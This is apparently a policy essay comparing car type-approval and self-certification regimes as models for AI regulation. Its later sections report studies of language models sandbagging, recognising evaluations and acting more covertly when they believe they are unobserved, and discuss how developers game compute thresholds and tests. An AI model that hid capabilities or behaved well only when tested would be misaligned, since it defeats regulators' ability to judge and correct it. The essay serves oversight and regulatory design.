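In the European Union, a public authority must approve a new car's design before the manufacturer can sell cars built to it, a system known as type approval. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its cars meet federal safety standards and the regulator tests some of them afterward. Cars are a useful comparison for AI because the EU applies a model-specific rule and the US applies a class rule to the same product.

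### Approval before sale in Europe

Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, a car manufacturer sends a description of its design to the approval authority of one EU country. A laboratory designated by the authority tests cars representative of the design, and the authority checks that the factory can keep building cars to that design. After approval, the manufacturer issues a certificate for each car, and the other EU countries must normally allow it on the road.

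The manufacturer chooses the country and pays its fees, which could tempt an authority to be lenient. To discourage manufacturers from seeking out the most lenient authority, the regulation bars them from applying in a second country after a refusal. The European Commission also reviews the national authorities, usually every five years.

Officials can inspect a car's software and algorithms. If a car meets every technical requirement but still presents a serious risk, they must refuse to approve it and send the other countries their reasons and evidence. An AI law could use a similar clause for dangers that its tests don't cover.

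After approval, the authority tests samples from the factory at least once every three years, unless a more specific rule sets another interval. If a test allows a range of settings, officials choose values at random so the manufacturer can't tune the car to known values. Each country also needs an independent market surveillance authority, which must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. A country with 2 million registrations must run at least 50 tests, including at least ten for emissions.

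### Certification by the manufacturer in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, writes standards for things like brakes and airbags but doesn't approve vehicles. It has tested cars for compliance since 1968. The vehicle safety chapter of the U.S. Code (2023) prohibits the sale of cars that don't comply and requires manufacturers to notify owners of defects and provide a remedy.

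In the United States, the manufacturer decides how to test its cars. NHTSA (2020) explains that the official test procedures apply to the agency's own tests, and that a manufacturer doesn't have to design a car so that officials can run those tests on it. This makes it easier to introduce an unusual design. In Europe, a manufacturer whose new technology conflicts with existing rules has to show that the technology is at least as safe, and the Commission must authorize the exemption. Developers of frontier AI models change their technology constantly, so a European-style system for AI would need to handle such exemptions quickly.

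The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, argues that self-certification encourages them to exceed the standards by a comfortable margin, because NHTSA can test any new car from any dealer. The incentive is real, but its strength depends on how many cars NHTSA tests and how severe the consequences of failing are.

Self-certification also depends on manufacturers reporting what they learn. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Its engineers had come across the problem about a decade earlier. The company's compensation fund accepted 124 death claims. Type approval might have missed the fault too, since it didn't appear in ordinary crash tests.

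Comparing road deaths can't show which system works better, because Europe and the United States also differ in their safety standards, roads, speeds and mix of vehicles. The evidence on emissions is better, but it compares weak approval systems with strong ones, because the United States also requires approval before sale for emissions.

### How one car's test covers others

An EU approval covers a "type" of car, which can include several variants, each with several versions. The main criteria for passenger cars are listed below, with a possible equivalent for AI.

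| Level | What the cars have in common | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Manufacturer and main body structure | Developer and pre-trained base model |
| Variant | Kind of engine, number of cylinders, driven axles | One set of post-trained weights |
| Version | Weight, engine power, seats, emissions level | Those weights with a particular filter and set of tools |

If one version's approval becomes invalid, the others keep theirs. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos would be two versions of one variant under this scheme, and officials could withdraw approval from either one alone. The hypothetical models A and B could never share an approval, because they come from different developers.

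A petrol car and an electric car can belong to the same type if they share a body, so regulators need narrower groups for emissions testing. They put cars with similar engines, fuel and exhaust treatment into a family and test a few. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the manufacturer test the configuration expected to pollute most. If that car passes, the others in its group should pass too.

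Regulators also use families to check cars that people already drive. The Swedish Transport Agency's *In-Service Conformity Report 2024* (2025) covers the agency's tests of 55 cars, one of which exceeded a limit. The agency then tested a fourth car from that family and passed the family as a whole. Testing so few cars per family is a good way to find a design fault that affects every car, but not an occasional manufacturing fault. If one car in ten is over the limit, three cars chosen at random will all pass 73 percent of the time.

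For some checks, authorities must choose vehicle families from a risk ranking that the Joint Research Centre prepares for the Commission. The ranking combines the severity of a possible deviation with its probability, which depends on how many cars from the family are on the market. An AI regulator with few testers could likewise start with the most widely used products.

To apply one AI model's test result to related models, officials would need to know which shared features determine the result. Engineers know that a car's emissions depend on its engine and exhaust treatment, not its paint. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have identical weights, so they could share a capability result, but not a result on resistance to misuse. Models that share only a base model could share far fewer results, because a small fine-tune can change behavior substantially.

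Officials would also need to know which sibling is likely to be the riskiest. For hacking skill, this is usually the version with the best tools and no filters, so a low score for that version should mean the others' scores are also low. Propensities don't follow a consistent order, since DeepSeek's reasoning model was more honest than its sibling, while Alibaba's reasoning models had worse motives than their siblings.

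If officials can't identify the worst sibling, the model they test has to pass by a margin. Suppose that the siblings' true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that officials test one at random. To be 95 percent confident that another sibling is also under the limit, they need:

margin = 1.645 × √2 × s ≈ 2.3 × s

The square root of two is there because both models can differ from the family average. If the limit on the vulnerability test is 77 and s is 3 points, the tested model must score 70 or less for its result to cover a sibling. If s is 10 points, it must score 53 or less. Model B, which scored 74, would pass its own test in both cases, but its result wouldn't cover a sibling. Officials would need a wider margin to allow for errors in the test itself or to cover many siblings at once.

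Checking that each copy matches the approved version is easier for AI than for cars. Two copies of a model's weights can be identical, and an inspector can confirm this by comparing their hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. The inspector would have to check the model's filters and tools separately.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

The best-known failure of vehicle approval involved Volkswagen diesel cars that passed laboratory tests but polluted heavily on the road. Regulators in both Europe and the United States had approved them.

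The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, started the investigation that exposed Volkswagen. It expected diesel cars to be cleaner in the United States than in Europe, where limits were looser. In 2013 it hired researchers at West Virginia University, who fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times as much as the limit allowed. A BMW mostly stayed near or below the limit. Both Volkswagens passed tests in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

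The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December, but California's regulator found that the repair hadn't worked. In September 2015, after the EPA and California demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The company had installed software that detected official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them.

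The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the first US notice covered about 482,000 cars. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the final US total at about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, the 2.0-liter cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and the 3.0-liter cars up to nine times. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) puts the worldwide total at nearly 11 million cars. About 8.5 million of these were in Europe, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment's *Type Approval Authorities’ EMIS hearings* (2016).

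Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over its 2.0-liter cars in the United States. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties (EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists both settlements).

American officials acted faster than European ones, but outsiders gave them the evidence. Annual approval then helped, because the EPA and California could refuse to certify Volkswagen's next diesels until the company explained the results. In Europe, the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities hadn't checked how cars performed outside the narrow approval test, according to Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil*. Transport & Environment is a campaign group, but its account is based on the authorities' own answers to a European Parliament inquiry.

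ICCT reports that diesels from virtually all manufacturers, not just one, emitted too much in normal driving. The OECD found that European limits on nitrogen oxides from diesels had fallen fivefold over several generations of standards, while emissions on the road had barely changed. Cheating explains only part of this, because the narrow laboratory test also let manufacturers build cars that met the limits in the test but emitted much more outside it.

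### Road tests and stronger powers

In 2017 the EU began requiring road tests of new car types, using portable equipment like that in the West Virginia study. At first, a car could emit on the road up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and the EU later reduced this allowance.

Molden, who runs the testing company Emissions Analytics, reports that diesel cars' road emissions stayed at about 0.5 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer from 1999 to 2017, then fell by roughly nine tenths. His company sells road testing, but TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) also credits the road tests with bringing diesels into compliance. Other technology improved over the same years, but a sudden fall after 18 years without progress is strong evidence that the new test made a difference.

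The 2018 regulation added independent checks. The Commission can now buy its own tests, but not from the laboratory that did the original approval test. Manufacturers must give qualified outside testers the data they need to repeat the official tests. The Commission can order EU-wide recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car. In the United States, the EPA added screening for cheating devices to its checks within days of the first Volkswagen notice.

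Official tests now find few violations. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports that no car failed its standard laboratory or road tests in 2023, though one failed a durability test. It also reports high emissions in some conditions, for example from a diesel car at high altitude. National authorities had checked these exceptions and, in principle, approved them, so a car could comply with the law and still pollute heavily at times.

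The European Court of Auditors welcomed the Commission's new powers but warned that their success would depend on national governments. *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain* reports that the auditors also thought manufacturers might find ways around the new tests and that the cost could limit independent testing. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify some technical requirements and tests.

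The reforms did little about older cars. US authorities made Volkswagen buy back or repair its cars, but up to 19.1 million vehicles with cheating devices, from Volkswagen and other manufacturers, are probably still on European roads, according to Transport & Environment's *Dieselgate 10-year anniversary*. ICCT, which also counts other manufacturers' vehicles, estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions remain in use.

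An AI regulator could copy the road tests by testing a service through ordinary accounts without telling the developer. This would also make the test harder for a model to detect.

### Software updates to an approved car

Modern cars receive software updates over the internet, so a car can change after its approval. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU has required for all new cars since July 2024, deals with this mainly by regulating the manufacturer's update process. The approval authority inspects the process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer has to keep records of the software in its cars, protect updates from tampering, and tell owners what an update changes. If an update fails, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

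Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the update could affect anything the approval covered. A change to automatic braking probably would, unlike a new navigation map, which probably wouldn't. If the approval is affected, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. The software for each approved system can carry an identification number that changes whenever an update leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can use this number to check whether a car's software matches its paperwork.

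When an approved design changes, the EU regulation lets the authority revise the file if no test needs repeating, extend the approval after further tests, or require a new approval. However, the manufacturer first decides whether an update affects the approval. If it wrongly decides that the update doesn't, officials may not find out until they audit its records or something goes wrong.

Certifying a process is more flexible than the FDA's change plans for medical devices, which specify future updates in advance. For AI, though, both approaches would work better for changes to a filter than for a new round of post-training.

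### Who holds a driverless car's permit

Vehicle law applies to the AI in driverless cars, with different rules for the car, its software and the company that operates it. Jaguar, which built many of the cars used by the robotaxi company Waymo, certifies that they meet federal standards. Recall law also covers the driving software. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because older versions of its software could cause them to drive into gates and chains, and it fixed the problem with an update.

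California also requires the operator to hold permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued Waymo one permit for driverless testing and another for deployment, or running the cars as a public service. On November 11, 2026, the DMV restricted both permits to keep Waymo off the state's freeways, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports.

California's DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents caused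 no collisions or injuries. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which *Fortune* reported in November, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That record is a good reason to let the cars keep running in general, but it doesn't show that they can handle freeway construction zones.

The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Because the restriction applies to the company's permits, Waymo can't avoid it by switching to another car or renaming its software. An operator permit also lets officials respond to the company's own conduct. In 2023, when the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, it said Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

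The order applies only in California, but Waymo paused its freeway service everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars presumably run much the same software in all of them, so a fault in a few California cars was evidence about the whole fleet.

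The EU, by contrast, has had rules since 2022 for approving a fully automated vehicle's driving system as part of the vehicle's type, so the approval covers a particular design and its software. National or local authorities can still decide where the vehicle may operate.

California's design would suit a hosted AI service, because one company controls the weights, the filters and the list of users. Officials could suspend a dangerous use, such as autonomous work on power grid software, and leave the rest of the service running, much as Waymo's cars can still drive on city streets. An operator permit would be much harder to enforce for open weights, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can become an operator.

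## How each design can be gamed

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests because approval depended on a good result. Under a capability-class rule, a developer may instead want a low result, because a lower count of training operations or a lower test score can exempt its model from requirements.

### Staying below a compute threshold

Training just under a threshold is more tempting when the planned run is only slightly above it, because the developer gives up less capability. Suppose a developer cuts a planned run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP by a sixth to avoid California's threshold. If capability rises with compute at the rate that Mertens and colleagues found for large models from major developers, a model that would have scored 50 percent on their knowledge test would score about 49 percent. Cutting a run of 5×10^26 FLOP to the same level would lower the score from 50 percent to about 42 percent.

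The leading companies have mostly been unwilling to accept a less capable model to stay under a compute threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues note in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025) that developers have tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of saving compute. The temptation to stay under a threshold is probably greater in the EU, which requires more work on each model than the American states do, and for companies that don't need the best model.

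A developer can use less compute without losing much capability if it can improve a model in ways that the legal count leaves out. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest that when a model builds on an earlier one, including by distillation, regulators multiply its count by up to about ten to reflect the compute saved. The hypothetical model B, trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, could then count as 5×10^25, which is above the EU threshold but still below California's. The correction is crude, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that it rests on experiments not designed to measure such savings.

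In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything the developer spent to produce the final system, including on training a teacher model. They supported the European Commission's draft guidelines on counting teacher models, but the final guidelines leave out the teacher's own training.

Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, because counting it would give a developer near the threshold a reason to skimp on safety training. The exemption also gives the developer a reason to label ordinary training as safety work, so Casper and colleagues want an itemized report that auditors can check.

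One recommendation is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to trigger the rules. The main definition in SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, instead covered models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so a developer could escape it by staying under either figure.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 had an anti-avoidance clause, which Pistillo and Villalobos describe. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators dropped the clause before passing the bill. The clause would have covered efficient models, but someone would have had to choose the benchmarks, and developers would have lost some of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive.

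### Checking the developer's figure

Compute rules in the EU and the United States rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to verify those figures. Outside estimates are too rough to show whether developers are clustering below the thresholds. Even Epoch AI's estimate of just under 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek V4 Pro isn't evidence that its developer deliberately stayed below a threshold.

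Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on the chips they used and one on the model's design. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, and the researchers would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of a violation. This check could expose a gross lie, but it would probably miss the small lies that a threshold encourages most, such as reporting 9×10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.2×10^25.

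Officials could get a third estimate from the energy used in training, or ask cloud companies for their billing records. But about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, and some developers are closely tied to their cloud provider or own their data centers. Counters built into the chips would be more direct, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure ones, and that getting enough of them into use would take four more years.

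Regulators can also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but an honest developer with better methods will seem just as suspicious as a dishonest one.

Penalties matter as well as detection. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer saves S by lying and would pay a fine of F, lying is unprofitable when the chance of getting caught is greater than:

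S / F

Suppose the developer would save €20 million by lying. With a turnover of €10 billion, it risks a fine of €300 million, so a 7 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. With a turnover of €200 million, the largest possible fine is €15 million, so the fine alone wouldn't make the lie unprofitable even if detection were certain. The Commission can also order a recall, which may worry a small company more.

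Employees often know the true figure, so whistleblowers may be the best protection against a small lie near the threshold. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to violations of the Act, and California and Illinois have their own whistleblower protections. These protections don't help against a developer that truthfully reports 9.9×10^24 FLOP, because it hasn't broken the rule.

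### Scoring low on a capability test

If a high score on a capability test brings duties, a developer that runs its own tests has a reason to test less thoroughly. It can lower the score without falsifying anything by giving the model weak instructions or too little time. An outsider may be unable to tell whether this was deliberate.

Suppose careful testing would give model B a score of 74, the cut-off is 70, and B's developer reports 69. Officials retest B on a fresh sample of 100 tasks and get 74. Two such scores typically differ by about 6 points by chance, so a 5-point gap does not show that the developer understated the score. With 1,000 tasks in each test, the typical difference falls to about 2 points, and the developer would need to explain a 5-point gap.

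Developers have a commercial reason to avoid low scores on some skills. Customers pay for models that program well, and a model that did so but seemed unable to find software flaws would attract attention. Few customers choose a model for its ability to plan work with pathogens, so a developer loses little by reporting a poor result there.

The EU's code of practice requires signatories to use test methods that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but CSET points out that signatories are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show in other ways that they comply, and may get more requests for information and access.

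A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute had one team build sandbagging models while another tried to detect them with ten methods. Further training on a correct demonstration of the task reliably restored the models' full performance. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This training is still useful to a regulator that mainly wants to know what the model can do, but officials need permission to train the model, which ordinary customer access to a closed model may not include.

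### Llama 4 and the version submitted for testing

When approval depends on good results, the developer has a reason to submit a version that does better than the one it sells. The best-documented AI example comes not from a regulator but from LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417.

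Meta's launch text, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), attributed Maverick's LMArena rating to "an experimental chat version," but the public could download only a different version. On April 8, LMArena said in a statement Willison quotes that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the tested model to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the tested version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its policies. When it tested the released version, that version ranked around 32nd, according to TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

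The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that a Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants." Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently, and it wasn't seeking legal permission. The released model ranked 15th of 101 on Epoch AI's capability index at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The customization seems to have improved the model's style much more than its abilities.

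The votes were genuine, but they were for a version of "Llama 4 Maverick" that the public couldn't download, so an official who relied on them would have approved a different product from the one released. An approval therefore has to identify the exact weights, for example by their hash, and someone has to test what customers get.

That is harder for a hosted service, because a customer can't see which weights produced an answer. A developer can also confuse testers without hiding anything. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, which were both legitimate but measured different things. One included the older model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

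### When a model recognizes a test

Checking the version isn't enough if the same weights behave differently during a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than that developer's older ones.

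These models had been asked to look for tests. Models mention that they might be in a test less often when unprompted, at least in their visible reasoning. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. Among cases with visible reasoning, models seemed to suspect a test in 19 percent of single-answer tasks and 6 percent of robot-control tasks. Most of these suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed unstated awareness of a test in 6.5 percent of cases and stated it in only 0.8 percent.

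Recognizing a test matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning of its o3 model. When they removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of cases where it suspected a test and 39 percent of cases where it didn't, although other differences between the cases could explain some of that gap.

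By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research that found evaluation awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this has only modestly affected its behavior so far. Regulators therefore can't apply one standard correction to every model's score.

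Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity that officials would need to know:

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in ordinary use

If o3's behavior without thoughts of testing is a fair guide to ordinary use, its differential was 13.2 − 24.2, or −11 percentage points. A regulator with a limit of 20 percent would have approved the model at 13.2 percent and rejected it at 24.2 percent. More runs of the same test wouldn't reveal this gap, because they would only measure the 13.2 percent more precisely.

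When a model can recognize a test, some conclusions from that test become less reliable than others. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has that skill, whether or not it recognized the simulation. A low rate of deception is much weaker evidence of good behavior, because a model might suppress deception when it thinks it is being watched. A single pre-release test is therefore better evidence that a model belongs in a high-capability class than that it behaves well.

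Discarding a test result is sometimes the honest choice. According to the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios because the model had often recognized them as tests. A law that required a pass on that test would have left officials without a usable result.

Better access gives testers more options. Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test in two of its models, and certain kinds of misaligned behavior increased somewhat. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It has a professional interest in deeper access, but its argument is sound, because users can't edit a model's reasoning or internal signals through an ordinary customer account.

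### Which countermeasures are law

The EU has gone furthest. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, the Commission can demand any level of access the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and the infrastructure hosting the model. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's tests. Because the Commission has to request access, the developer will still know a test is coming, but it may not learn what the testers asked. Switching off logging does not stop the model from recognizing a test.

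| Countermeasure | What it makes harder | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative counting | Leaving later training out of the compute total | In force in the EU and California; the EU omits a teacher model's own training |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Training an equally capable model just below the threshold | Dropped from California's SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Overlapping criteria | Escaping a class by staying under one number | In force in the EU, where the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP |
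| Tests hidden from the developer | Preparing for the questions | The Commission can have logging switched off |
| Checks on the deployed version | Submitting one version and selling another | The Commission can demand access to the weights and hosting infrastructure |
| Whistleblower protection | False reports about compute or tests | In force in the EU and California; Illinois from January 2027 |

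The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so an unusually capable model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP can still be regulated. This power is probably the most useful of these provisions against threshold avoidance, because officials don't have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate. They do have to notice the model and show that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

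### Which failures are easier to see

A developer that games a compute threshold usually still produces a capable model. Once the model is released, anyone can see that it performs as well as regulated models, even if nobody can prove how much compute it took. If a developer submits one version for testing and releases another, outsiders can also expose the switch fairly easily if they can test both, as they could with Llama 4.

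A deliberately low capability score is harder to spot, particularly if the test is secret, as it is in the United States. Outsiders may notice after release that a model is good at hacking, but they can't show that it should have scored above a threshold they have never seen.

An approval based on good behavior in tests can fail without any visible sign. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the approved weights and the weights on sale will still be identical, and every document will be accurate. The first evidence may be the harm that the approval was supposed to prevent, and customers who trust the approval may be slower to look for that harm.

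## What each design costs, and the case for regulating the developer

Careful testing takes skilled staff and time, and regulators are short of both. How much a rule costs depends heavily on how many separate decisions it requires, which is one reason to regulate AI developers instead of models. A rough formula for the yearly cost of any design is:

total cost = N × D × (c + t × w) + E

N is the number of models the rule covers, D is the number of official decisions per model, and c is what the agency and the developer spend on each decision. Each decision delays a release by t days, and each day of delay costs the developer and its customers w. E is the expected cost of wrong decisions, including harm from dangerous models officials allow and losses from safe models they block. Under a class rule, D is close to zero, but developers still pay for the tests and reports it requires.

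### A worked example

Suppose officials must approve 15 new models a year. Kumar and Manning expected about that many each year to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Epoch AI's forecast implies that roughly 60 models a year will exceed 10^26 FLOP between 2027 and 2030.

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, costs about $350,000 a year. It adds 10 percent for other overhead, then 18 percent for contractors and computing. If a review takes ten people a month, which is an assumption, the agency spends:

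10 × ($350,000 / 12) × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $380,000

CAISI's record suggests that this is plausible. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, plus a $10 million loan. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations, so even if it had spent all the money on them, they would have cost less than $1 million each on average.

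The example takes its 30-day delay from the White House order of June 2026. An unsigned draft from May allowed up to 90 days (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), and some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*). Both the draft and the order made the review voluntary, so the example shows what the same wait would cost if it were compulsory.

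The remaining inputs are assumptions:

- The developer spends $1 million on each decision, or on the tests and reports for each model under a class rule.
- A day's delay costs $1 million for a new model and $200,000 for an update.
- Each model gets four updates a year. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so this is a moderate rate.
- Under the class rule, officials check one model in five after release.

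| Design | Decisions a year | Testers needed | Reviews and compliance | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rule, 15 models | 3 | 3 | $16 million | None |
| Approval of 15 new models | 15 | 13 | $21 million | $450 million |
| Approval of 15 new models and all updates | 75 | 63 | $104 million | $810 million |
| Approval of 60 new models | 60 | 50 | $83 million | $1.8 billion |
| Approval of 60 new models and all updates | 300 | 250 | $414 million | $3.2 billion |

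In every row that requires approval, waiting costs far more than the reviews. The figure for a day's delay is a guess, but for new models, waiting costs more than the reviews whenever a day's delay costs more than $46,000. With 15 new models, a 90-day review would raise the cost of waiting to $1.35 billion, and a 14-day review would cut it to $210 million.

An agency that works faster can therefore pay for itself. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year, $74 million more than its regular appropriation. On these assumptions, the extra money would be worth spending if it shortened the wait for each of the 15 models by five days.

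The wait could also be much shorter than the review if officials test a model while the developer is still doing its own safety tests. If officials finish before the developer is ready to release the model, approving 15 new models would cost only about $5 million a year more than the class rule.

For 15 models with 60 updates between them, requiring a decision on every update multiplies the number of reviews by five. Officials could give updates a lighter check instead. If two people spent a week on each update, reviewing all the models and updates would take 15 testers instead of 63. But a week may be too short to find emergent misalignment in a fine-tuned version.

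The table leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which could outweigh all the costs it lists. With the full 30-day wait, approving 15 new models costs about $455 million a year more than the class rule. To justify that expense, approval would have to prevent nearly one catastrophe every two years if each cost $1 billion, or one every 220 years if each cost $100 billion. Officials will also wrongly hold back some safe models, and holding back one for six months would add about $180 million. The choice between the designs therefore depends much more on how likely and how costly a catastrophe is, and on whether officials would spot the dangerous model, than on the price of a review.

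### What regulators can handle

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit in July. CAISI has about 30 people. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the British science ministry.

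If all these people did nothing but review models in teams of ten, the EU unit could complete about 48 reviews a year, CAISI 36 and the British institute 120. All three could handle 15 new models a year, but only the British institute could handle 60, or 15 with full reviews of their updates. None could handle 300 decisions. An agency that receives 60 applications a year but can complete only 48 reviews will have a backlog of 24 models after two years, or six months of work.

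These estimates are generous because the staff have other work. The EU unit has to supervise developers' paperwork as well as test models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes how the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, but Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warns that few people are qualified. He cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

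The US center, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November the center had been renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. The administration has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

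Money alone won't solve the problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Government agencies also compete with one another for staff. At least two members of the EU AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Agencies also can't save much by running cheaper tests. IFP points out that, besides elicitation, testers have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem or the question was faulty. The British institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An overloaded agency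 could meet its deadlines with shallow tests, but it would then approve more models that are dangerous.

### Who bears the cost

Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small developers. A $1 million bill is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $10 million. If each regulatory decision cost that much, the smaller company would spend half its revenue on five decisions a year. The government could charge small companies lower fees, but they would still have to wait for each decision. A large company can keep selling its previous model while it waits, whereas a startup may have no other product.

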